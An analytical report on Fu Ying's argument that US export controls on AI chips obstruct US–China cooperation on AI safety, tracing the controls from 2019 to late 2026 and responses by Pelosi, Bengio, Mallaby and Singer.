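# Fu Ying's argument that US technology controls obstruct cooperation on AI safety

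## Fu Ying and the US technology controls she criticises

Fu Ying is a retired Chinese diplomat who writes and speaks about the international politics of artificial intelligence. Since 2019 she has argued that China and the United States need to work together to keep AI safe and under human control, and that US efforts to hold back Chinese technology obstruct this cooperation. Those efforts include export controls, government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to another country or require a licence for it. The most important of these goods for AI are advanced chips and the machines that make them. However, Fu usually writes about US restrictions in general terms and seldom names chips or particular rules.

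### Career and standing

Fu was China's ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, and then vice minister of foreign affairs. She later chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and founded the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By 2019 her public work included AI. That year she led the drafting of a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable, and CISS began a joint project on AI-enabled weapons with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In November she sat on a Beijing panel with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Fu writes in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* that she asked there whether China and the United States would cooperate or "use technology to weaken or harm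 one another".

Fu speaks on AI without holding a government post, which gives her more freedom than a serving official, but her views stay close to official policy. In the same essay she credits China's approach to AI governance to the guidance of "President Xi Jinping's Thought on Diplomacy", describes the government's AI initiatives approvingly, and criticises no Chinese policy. She faults Washington for a "Cold War mentality and zero-sum logic", a pairing familiar from Chinese foreign ministry briefings.

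The fullest outside account of Fu's influence is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Singer and colleagues count her among a handful of "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected people outside the ministries who bring ideas into policy. The group also includes Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Their main achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions that they launched in Paris in February 2025 as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Fu's name is not on the association's website, but Singer and colleagues call her its "public champion" because she announced it at the Paris event and in the *South China Morning Post*.

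It is harder to tell how much of the state supports Fu. She wrote that the association had government support, which Singer and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, find credible, but they could not establish what the relationship was or which ministry gave the support. They add that university presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, that research priorities follow national ones, and that academics at places like Tsinghua often pass policy ideas to the leadership. People worried about catastrophic AI risk are a minority in this system, since most Chinese AI policy is about growth, although Singer and colleagues think a speech by Xi may reflect the group's influence. Fu's texts are therefore good evidence of a position that China's foreign-policy establishment can accept, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would concede in a negotiation.

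### Why chips matter and how the controls work

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which its developers adjust gradually as the model processes enormous amounts of text and other data. This takes a vast number of simple calculations, most of which can run in parallel. Graphics processors, such as those designed by the US company Nvidia, do this well, and training a leading model occupies many thousands of them for weeks or months. Running the finished model also takes chips, because every answer requires another pass through the parameters, so the computing needed grows with each user and automated agent. A developer with fewer or weaker chips can make up some of the difference with better software, but it will still run fewer experiments, train fewer large models and serve fewer customers.

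Chips are also easier to control than most of what goes into AI. They are physical objects that a few companies make and customs officers can count, whereas software and research papers cross borders in seconds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the government's two main instruments. The first is the licence rule, which applies to goods. The bureau lists items by technical performance, and anyone who wants to send a listed item to certain countries must apply for a licence. The outcome depends largely on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application and may well approve it.

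The bureau limits the performance of AI chips using a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though no longer the company's best, has a TPP of just under 16,000. A second limit applies to memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, which matters a good deal for running models.

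The second instrument is the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts exports according to who the buyer is. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government list foreign persons whom it judges a threat to national security or foreign policy and restrict exports to them, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out. Suppliers then need a licence even for ordinary goods that they could otherwise ship without one. The list includes an institution in Fu's own field, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to CnAISDA and has done substantial work on testing the safety of AI models. Singer and colleagues warn that this listing could hinder foreign contact with the association's members.

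Both instruments apply outside the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, so the United States claims authority over goods that foreign firms produce with American technology or tools. The licence requirement also depends on where a company is headquartered, so a supplier needs a licence to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia, just as it does to supply the parent in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in guidance dated 31 May.

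### The controls from 2019 to late 2026

In May 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List. A year later it also required foreign chipmakers that used US tools to get a licence before making chips Huawei had designed. These measures were severe, but they targeted only one company and its affiliates.

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to any buyer in China. It also restricted the help that American citizens could give to advanced Chinese chip plants. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would strictly guard a small number of critical technologies and leave other trade alone.

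The US later widened the controls. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that fell just inside the limits, and in October 2023 the bureau tightened those limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade law firm's summary, records that the bureau also added more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement for such equipment to 21 more countries under US arms embargoes. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system and also controlled the parameters of some advanced models.

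Unusually, that rule offered access to top US models and large chip clusters to buyers "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, before the rule came into operation, the second Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The same announcement warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

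The administration then stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Members of Congress from both parties objected. The arrangement is awkward to defend on security grounds, since sharing the revenue does not make a dangerous export safer.

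A bigger concession followed in January 2026. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the H200 and similar chips moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. By the bureau's own performance measure the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20. The conditions are strict:

- The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer.
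- Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half the volume that the company has shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent US laboratory must test the chips before they leave.
- The recipient must screen its customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the change that November, during a trade truce with China, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

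Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still get round the rules by renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. In November 2026 this became a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department filed a new rule, which has been in force since 19 November.

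The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 760 H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer belongs to a US company, because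 the bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The rule also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule.

President Trump left the same day for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi. Asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, he suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, the Associated Press reported. So Fu is not alone in thinking that controls can harm diplomatic relations, though Trump was talking about a fragile trade truce, not AI safety.

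More restrictions may come. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities. A few days later, Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said controls would tighten if the government confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Bills in Congress would let legislators review chip licences and would press the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

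*Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, at home or by renting. The firm estimates that the US advantage in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold if Washington enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and also withdrew the H200 licences.

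### Decoupling and the declared purpose of the controls

Critics in both countries often call these measures decoupling, the deliberate separation of two countries' trade, supply chains, technology and research. Export controls are one means to it, alongside tariffs and limits on investment and joint research. US officials have generally rejected the word. Sullivan said in 2023 that the administration was for "de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling", meaning that it wanted to reduce dangerous dependence and keep the rest of the relationship. The separation is incomplete. Licensed chips may still go to China, and Fu herself cites Stanford University figures indicating that American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more AI papers between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other two countries. Some of the separation also comes from China. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to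 do without US chips to build up its own industry.

The government's stated reason for the controls is national security. In its press release on the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to promote American technology abroad but to keep the sensitive part of it from being "exploited in ways that threaten U.S. national security". ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI, under an executive order.) In the text of the rule, the bureau says it is concerned that rivals could use large amounts of computing power to train and run models that support military and intelligence work. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation. They do not include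 loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

A second aim in the official texts is to stay ahead of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security opened its January 2026 rule with "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", and it explained the conditions on H200 sales partly as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. In September 2022, Sullivan said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Fu describes the controls as "continuous restrictions designed to impede China's technological development". The US government would not describe them that way, and her phrase leaves out the military uses that American officials cite first. But the stated wish to stay ahead of China gives her description a fair amount of support.

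## Her argument that US restrictions make AI less safe

Fu considers the US restrictions unfair to China, but she also thinks that they make AI harder for anyone to control, Americans included. She put this case most fully in February 2025, on a panel during the AI Action Summit in Paris and then in the *South China Morning Post*, where Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, reasons roughly as follows:

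1. Countries that work together can keep AI under control, while countries at odds are likely to lose control of it.
2. Global cooperation on AI requires both China and the United States.
3. US efforts to block China's technological progress have spoiled the conditions for working together.
4. Geopolitical interference is therefore an AI safety concern in its own right.

She gives each step only a sentence or two, with little evidence.

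### What she told Kissinger

The first step in Fu's argument comes from a 2019 conversation in Beijing. As she tells it, Henry Kissinger said he was worried about AI safety and asked for the Chinese view. She replied that if the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity, they should be able to keep AI under control. But if countries stayed at odds, and even turned advanced AI systems on each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

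Fu's accounts of the occasion for her discussion with Kissinger differ. In the newspaper article, she connects it with the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing. CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the record of what she said in Paris, calls it an "AI safety roundtable". In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, her later essay for the journal *Horizons*, she places it at the New Economy Forum. In that account, she first asks about cooperation, and Kissinger answers by warning that two diverging powers would compete across the entire world.

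The event was almost certainly the New Economy Forum. Fu's speaking notes for it survive in Chinese and English. Fu (2020), *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* ("Fu Ying's remarks on AI at the New Economy Forum"), contains her remarks to a panel with Kissinger and Eric Schmidt on 21 November 2019. She opened by saying that superintelligent AI was still far off, then asked the question she recalls in *Horizons*. The notes do not include her famous reply about the machines, though she may well have made it in the discussion afterwards, which speaking notes would not cover. Its familiar wording comes from her recollection more than five years later.

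Her wording is also stronger in English than in Chinese. *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, Zhao's news report of the Paris panel, quotes her as saying that the two countries "can always find a way to control the machine". CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), the Chinese record of the same remarks, records her as saying only that humanity ought to have a chance of controlling the machines if countries cooperated, and that the machines' odds would probably improve if countries did not.

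The more cautious claim, that hostility makes AI more dangerous, is much easier to defend than the claim that cooperation would guarantee control. An agreement between governments would not tell engineers how to control a system more capable than they are. Fu does not explain in the 2025 article how hostility would increase the danger, but an earlier text contains part of an answer. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) is a pair of essays on military AI by Fu and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of the Brookings Institution. Fu warns that attackers may be unable to limit the damage from AI-enabled weapons, and that one country could corrupt another's training data so that commanders receive false intelligence. Either could escalate a conflict. But these are cases of people misusing or misjudging unreliable machines,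 which is a different danger from a machine "gaining the upper hand". Her remark to Kissinger treats the two dangers as one.

### Two indispensable countries and two crossing lines

Since 2019, Fu has argued in much the same terms that China and the United States are central because the United States leads in inventing AI, China leads in applying it on a large scale, and neither can monopolise progress. But her reply to Kissinger also included "the rest of humanity", and in her essay alongside Allen's she wrote that no one or two countries could solve the problem alone. Her claim that cooperation between the two is necessary seems right as long as both can build dangerous systems, since an agreement would not restrain a country outside it. A supporter of the controls could answer that they are meant to keep China so far behind that its participation matters less. In 2019, Fu thought that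 pressure would lead China to find other partners or develop its own technology.

Fu writes that consistent US efforts to block China's technological progress have been "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation", and that "some major countries" are trying to shut down collaborative platforms. She does not name any export rule, company or platform. The Chinese record from CISS uses a harsher phrase that means "technology blockade and suppression" (科技封锁和打压), which could cover chip controls, the blacklisting of companies, investment limits or all of these. Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept some of that tone in English, reporting in *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025) that she had spoken of an American effort to "blockade" China's technology.

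To show why the timing is so bad, Fu asks readers to imagine a graph of the 2020s. The line for technological innovation rises ever more steeply, while the line for relations between China and the United States falls. The two lines have now crossed, which she says "should never have happened but has come to be seen as almost inevitable". In the Chinese version, the line for relations fluctuates rather than falls.

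The graph illustrates a fair worry, that countries are losing the ability to cooperate just as they need to cooperate more. Anyone who expects rapid progress in AI should share it. The point where the lines cross means nothing, because the lines measure different things and a change of scale would move it. The graph also doesn't show why relations fell, and someone who blamed Chinese conduct for the decline could draw the same two lines.

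Fu's last step is to call geopolitical interference a "third level" of concern about AI safety. The first level is the risk from using AI in areas such as finance, city management, healthcare and research, and the second is the risk from future, more advanced AI. Those two levels cover ways AI might cause harm, while the third is a reason people might fail to prevent it. Fu therefore lists US policy as a safety concern alongside faulty or uncontrollable software. This makes some sense, since an obstacle to safety work is a safety problem. But the same reasoning would apply to anything China did that made cooperation harder, such as secrecy about its military AI, and Fu does not apply it there.

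### How the argument developed

Fu began with a general theory of US-China relations. *China and US Should Prepare for An Era of “Co-Opetition”* (Fu, 2020), which does not mention AI, describes three possible futures. The best is "coopetition", her word for a relationship in which the two countries keep up the cooperation they need and manage a competition they can't avoid. The worst is full confrontation. In the third, which falls between these, the countries drift and each puts off its final choice. She wrote that forces in Washington were already trying to decouple the two countries "as a prelude for confrontation". CISS posted the article in April 2020, but she must have written it in the second half of 2019, because it refers to the leaders' June meeting in Osaka and to a trade deal that was still only hoped for.

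Fu (2019) brought decoupling and AI together in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*, a speech to the New Economy Forum that a website on US–China relations published that December. Her argument was largely economic, though she also mentioned common rules for safe AI. American companies led in technology, "especially semiconductors", while China had the largest market of users, whose activity helped developers improve their algorithms faster. Chinese and American researchers had co-written 4,000 AI papers in five years. If the United States forced decoupling, she argued, China would turn elsewhere or develop its own solutions, and American companies would lose influence.

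In the speech, Fu also recommended that Beijing publish good translations of its main documents and correct misunderstandings promptly. She thought that American fears came partly from a misreading of China's 2017 AI plan, which aimed to make the country a major innovation centre by 2030, not the only one. Her recommendation treats distrust as largely a problem of communication. It would not reassure an American official who understood the plan and objected to what China might do with the technology.

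Fu (2020) made her most specific complaints about US policy in *Cooperative Competition Is Possible Between China and the U.S.*, published in the *New York Times* on 24 November 2020, shortly after Joe Biden's election. She accused Washington of "bullying" Huawei and said it should instead encourage American firms to work and compete with the company. She called the attempt to block TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, unfair because the government had not publicly proved its security claims. She wanted a level playing field for Chinese companies in the United States, and accepted that Beijing should deal with American companies' legitimate concerns about intellectual property, cybersecurity and privacy. Near the end, she listed AI governance among the global problems that call for joint effort, but she did not say that the treatment of Huawei or TikTok made it harder to govern AI.

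Three weeks later, by contrast, her essay alongside Allen's in *Noema* magazine made a detailed case for joint rules on military AI and didn't mention the controls. Fu and Allen both treated the moment as a rare opportunity. Fu thought a complete ban on AI weapons was unattainable and preferred to bring such weapons under existing international law, with limits on the damage they could do and a defined role for human commanders. She urged the two governments to start official discussions, exchange and translate documents, and support academic contacts, and she set no preconditions. A joint publication with a retired American general was perhaps the wrong place to complain about Huawei, but the essay shows that she could make the whole case for cooperation on AI without mentioning US restrictions.

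AI was only a small part of her public writing in this period. Her author page on China-US Focus, the website that had published the 2019 speech, lists ten articles from November 2020 to September 2025, and only one is about AI. Another, from April 2025, is about the synthetic opioid fentanyl and calls for sustained cooperation, "not economic coercion". She makes the same kind of argument about AI, that American pressure ruins cooperation against a shared danger.

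By the time Fu spoke in Paris, US controls had moved on from Huawei to the chips that AI depends on, and she now presented US restrictions as a safety problem. In the *Horizons* essay, she also accused Washington of having "shown little willingness to engage with China on international AI governance". CIRSD, the think tank that publishes the journal, dates the issue to autumn 2025 on its contents page (*Horizons Autumn 2025 / Issue No. 32*, 2025), but much of the essay appears to be older. It repeats a passage of the 2019 speech almost word for word. Its "more recent" example of US policy is from May 2023, and it describes Europe as still advancing its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Only the account of Chinese policy runs up to September 2025.

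The date matters because she criticizes "the sitting U.S. administration", which was Biden's in mid-2023 and Trump's by publication. Her complaint about unwillingness to talk fits mid-2023 better, because the two governments met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later in the essay she counts bilateral dialogue with the United States among China's achievements.

In 2026 Fu discussed US pressure again, but not its effect on AI safety. China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference*, a summary of her reflections on that February's meeting, reports her view that China had resisted American tariffs and "tech pressures", although US strategy in Asia remained competitive at its core. One of her hopes was that China could advance technological cooperation. In June, after a summit at which the US and Chinese presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, her colleagues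 at CISS made an argument close to hers about AI safety, in milder language. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, warn that treating technology too much as a security matter deepens mistrust, and that safety cooperation then becomes politically difficult "precisely when it is most necessary".

### How restrictions could make AI less safe

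"Poisoning the atmosphere" is a metaphor, and Fu's texts suggest at least three different things that it could stand for.

The most obvious way US restrictions could make AI less safe is by reducing trust. Governments that share information about dangerous AI need some confidence that the other side isn't using the exchange to gain an advantage. Xiao and colleagues give a more concrete example than Fu does. When an AI system fails and causes damage abroad, the affected country has to judge whether it was an accident or an attack, and it is more likely to assume an attack if relations are hostile. Technology controls could well add to that hostility, particularly when American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead.

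It is unclear how much the controls add to the other obstacles to cooperation. In the *New York Times*, Fu lists many other grievances, including Taiwan, the South China Sea, US criticism of China's political system and the treatment of Chinese students. Lifting every chip control would leave these in place. Her favourite comparison, with the Cold War, also complicates her argument. She points out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached arrangements for restraint, but they did so while the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Rivals can evidently make agreements under export controls if they are frightened enough. Fu would presumably reply that the two countries went through several near-disasters first, and in 2019 she asked whether the world needed a bigger crisis to find the right path. On that view, the controls delay cooperation and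 make the wait more dangerous, which is a weaker claim than that they prevent it.

Restrictions may also make AI less safe by keeping scientists apart. AI research grew through international collaboration, as Fu said in 2019, so a break in contacts would slow the spread of safety methods and warnings. But in *Horizons*, Fu writes that academic and civil exchanges "have not ceased", and she offers the joint project of CISS and Brookings as an encouraging example. That project held its fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026, when more than 40 people discussed loss of control and other risks, according to CISS (2026). These meetings can't show how many other collaborations never began. Still, a licence rule for chips does not stop two researchers from comparing safety tests. Blacklisting institutions and creating obstacles for students are more likely to do that, so the argument about lost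 contacts applies mainly to those measures.

Fu's third concern is the loss of complementary strengths. She says American companies, backed by enormous capital, lead in the "virtual world" of cutting-edge models, while China, with its manufacturing and vast market, leads in the "real world" of applications. She believes combining the two would be the best path to safe and responsible AI "if history is a guide", though she cites no historical case. In 2019 she used nearly the same contrast to argue that cooperation would make AI progress *faster*, and she gives no new reason for the change in her conclusion.

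This is the weakest part of her case. Wide use in factories and hospitals can reveal faults that a laboratory would miss, and American developers might learn from it. But combining American models with Chinese industry would also speed up the technology's development, making the rising line on her graph steeper. For someone whose main fear is loss of control, that could be a reason not to combine them.

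Fu Ying is concerned with what restrictions do to the relationship between China and the United States, so her argument depends on how Beijing and Washington react to them. She does not make the more direct argument in these texts that a shortage of chips leaves Chinese developers with less computing power for testing whether their models are safe.

### Whether the controls would have to go first

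In these texts, Fu never offers Chinese cooperation on AI safety in exchange for the United States lifting its controls. She came closest to setting a condition two days after the Paris panel, when she told French journalists that China preferred cooperation with the United States "but there must be mutual respect", according to China Daily's *Cooperation key to global AI development* (2025). She added that AI should not be used to promote hegemony. In the Paris remarks published by CISS, the Chinese position is that each country should respect the other's "core interests and major concerns". Beijing could count access to technology among those concerns, but it could also accept much smaller steps as a sign of respect, such as regular official talks or an end to rhetoric about containing China.

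Her other writing and work suggest that she wants cooperation even if the restrictions remain. Her concept of coopetition assumes that the two countries will keep competing, although she wants the competition to be "benign" and is unlikely to describe a ban on chip sales that way. The *Noema* essay called for official talks on AI when Huawei had already been on the US blacklist for a year and a half. The centre she founded has continued its dialogue with Americans through every later round of controls.

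Fu seems to see the restrictions as a serious, self-inflicted obstacle that the United States should remove for its own sake, but not as a reason for China to refuse to talk. Xiao and colleagues similarly ask Washington for "a shift in mindset" and propose joint discussion of safety testing and better communication about AI incidents, without making either depend on chip sales. Fu does not give the details a negotiator would need, including which restrictions do the most damage, whether she would accept narrow ones aimed at military uses, and what China would do for AI safety if the United States relaxed them.

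## How Western politicians, scientists and analysts have answered

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, publicly answered Fu's question about Huawei in Munich in 2020, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio debated technology with Fu on a panel in Paris in 2025. According to published accounts, neither addressed Fu's claim that US restrictions make AI less safe. Fuller answers come from policy analysts who write about export controls and AI talks without mentioning her.

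### Nancy Pelosi in Munich

On 14 February 2020, Pelosi told the Munich Security Conference that China was using Huawei to export its "digital autocracy", and she urged other countries to keep the company out of their 5G networks. A delegate from China's legislature then took the microphone. The transcript from Pelosi's office, *Speaker Pelosi Remarks at Munich Security Conference* (2020), does not name the delegate, but Lau's *Chinese diplomat's challenge to Nancy Pelosi signals concerted fightback, starting with Huawei* identifies her as Fu.

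Fu said that technology was a tool, and that China's Communist-led political system had survived after the country let in Microsoft, IBM and Amazon, along with four generations of Western mobile technology. She asked whether Pelosi really thought democracy was "so fragile that it could be threatened by this single high tech company".

Pelosi replied that Huawei had started by copying American technology. She said Americans did not want to emulate a system that arrested Uighurs and undermined democracy in Hong Kong, and that people who valued human rights and the free flow of information should not "go near Huawei". She wanted countries to build an alternative together. She did not explain how a foreign company's equipment would change a country's politics. Her closest answer came earlier in the session, when she compared a communications network to a highway and argued that an autocratic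 government should not dominate it.

In *My take-aways from 2020 Munich Security Conference*, Fu (2020) wrote that Pelosi had been "parroting the prepared script" and had trouble answering, and that many in the room appreciated the challenge. She was right about the audience's reaction, since Pelosi herself remarked on the people applauding at the back. But the audience also applauded Peter Limbourg of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, who told Fu that her argument would be more credible if China let in his channel, the BBC, Twitter and Facebook. His reply weakened her argument more than Pelosi's did. China had welcomed Western equipment and software but blocked the Western services that carried political speech, so Beijing evidently did not treat all technology as a neutral tool.

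Nobody mentioned AI, and Fu had not yet made her argument about safety, but Pelosi's answer is still relevant to it. Pelosi believed that the United States had a legitimate reason to restrict Huawei, whereas Fu treats such restrictions as attempts to hold China back. Pelosi also pointed out that the two countries were working together on climate change despite their disputes, which suggests that technology restrictions need not ruin cooperation against a shared danger. In August 2022, however, Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in retaliation for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The suspension supports Fu's view that hostility spreads into areas where both countries need to cooperate, although the dispute was over Taiwan, not technology.

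### Yoshua Bengio in Paris

Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, in which 96 experts reviewed the evidence on AI risks. On 10 February 2025, he, Fu and Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to the Biden administration, discussed AI safety at a side event of the Paris summit.

The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* describes "heated exchanges". Fu thanked Bengio for a "very, very long" report, said the Chinese translation came to about 400 pages, and admitted she had not finished it. She also explained why China had called its own body a network, which the BBC took as a dig at the AI Safety Institute's name. The trade site Silicon UK repeated this account in *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, using the phrase "veiled jabs".

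CISS, Fu's own centre, gave a friendlier account of the occasion. The English version mentions a "lively discussion", and the Chinese version calls it serious but humorous. CISS left out the joke about the report's length but included Fu's praise for one sentence in it. Zhao's article in the *South China Morning Post* led with Fu's appeal for the two countries to face the risks together.

CISS had an obvious reason to make the panel sound pleasant, but the details the BBC reported hardly amount to a clash: some teasing about a long document, a remark about a name, and one real disagreement in which both speakers gave some ground.

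That disagreement was about open-source AI, meaning models whose trained parameters, and sometimes code, anyone may download, run and modify. Fu argued that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the big companies' secrecy makes people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals use the technology. He conceded that "from a safety point of view" it was easier to find problems in the Chinese model DeepSeek, which had caused a sensation a few weeks earlier, than in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Fu accepted that open-source models carry risks.

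They were talking about different dangers. Fu has a good point about finding faults, since outside researchers can examine an open model directly. But faults in an open model are harder to fix. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, whereas nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can also remove the safeguards. In the spring 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, the journalist Mallaby gives the example of a large cyberattack in Mexico. The attackers were using Claude and ChatGPT, and the companies behind those models were able to cut them off, which the publisher of an open model could not have done.

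Bengio's objection therefore gets stronger as models get better at hacking or biology. It also applies to a goal of CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety network that Fu champions. The network wants the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", according to its launch document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce. That would be very difficult once a model's parameters were public.

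On the panel, Fu also regretted that relations between China and the United States were "falling in the wrong direction" and harming joint work on risks. None of the accounts includes a reply from Bengio or Nelson to this, or to her complaint about American efforts to block Chinese technology. Bengio does seem to share her belief that rivals should cooperate on AI safety. He co-wrote *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the security risks of such work depend on the area. He has since joined Chinese scientists in a declaration asking governments to recognise the common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. These views do not imply that Washington is to blame for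 the lack of cooperation.

### Chips for safety

Before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, American analysts were debating "chips for safety", a proposed bargain in which the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The debate largely concerns Fu's central claim, that the controls obstruct cooperation, although the analysts were not replying to her.

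Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, comes closest to agreeing with Fu. He supported the controls in 2023 because he expected them to give the United States a big lead. In May 2026 he told The Wire China that he had changed his mind, partly because of an eight-day book tour in China, where people kept raising AI safety unprompted. He called the controls "an act of aggression". He said loosening them to get a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering", though he wouldn't give them up for nothing. He thought the United States had little to lose, since China was only about six months behind despite the controls.

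Mallaby admits that some 30 conversations are weak evidence about a country's policy. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything but accelerating. His view that the controls discouraged China from talking has better support. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker from the Biden administration recalls that China initially gave the idea of AI talks a "cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls.

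Mallaby accepts nearly all of Fu's argument. On his podcast he suggested that the Biden administration had to choose between treating China as the enemy and recruiting it to keep AI away from terrorists and rogue states. But he disagrees with her about open-source AI. The agreement he has in mind would stop China, and then everyone else, from publishing powerful models, whereas Fu considers openness safer. Chinese companies may be less committed to openness than she is, since the head of one told Mallaby he was unsure how much longer his firm could keep publishing its models.

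Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote its study of CnAISDA, wants the US and China to discuss AI safety without a deal over chips. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that any chips-for-safety deal "ought to be rejected in 2026, just as it was rejected in 2024", but he doesn't explain why. He would have the two governments discuss how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Each side would keep some information to itself, such as its methods for getting models to reveal sensitive data.

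Singer agrees with Fu that the US and China must lead, because they would have to build the foundation for a global effort, but he disagrees that US technology controls stand in the way. He thinks talks have become possible because both sides now take extreme risks seriously. He mentions that Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, has developed its own tests for such risks, and that a co-founder of the US company Anthropic called the results similar to his own company's.

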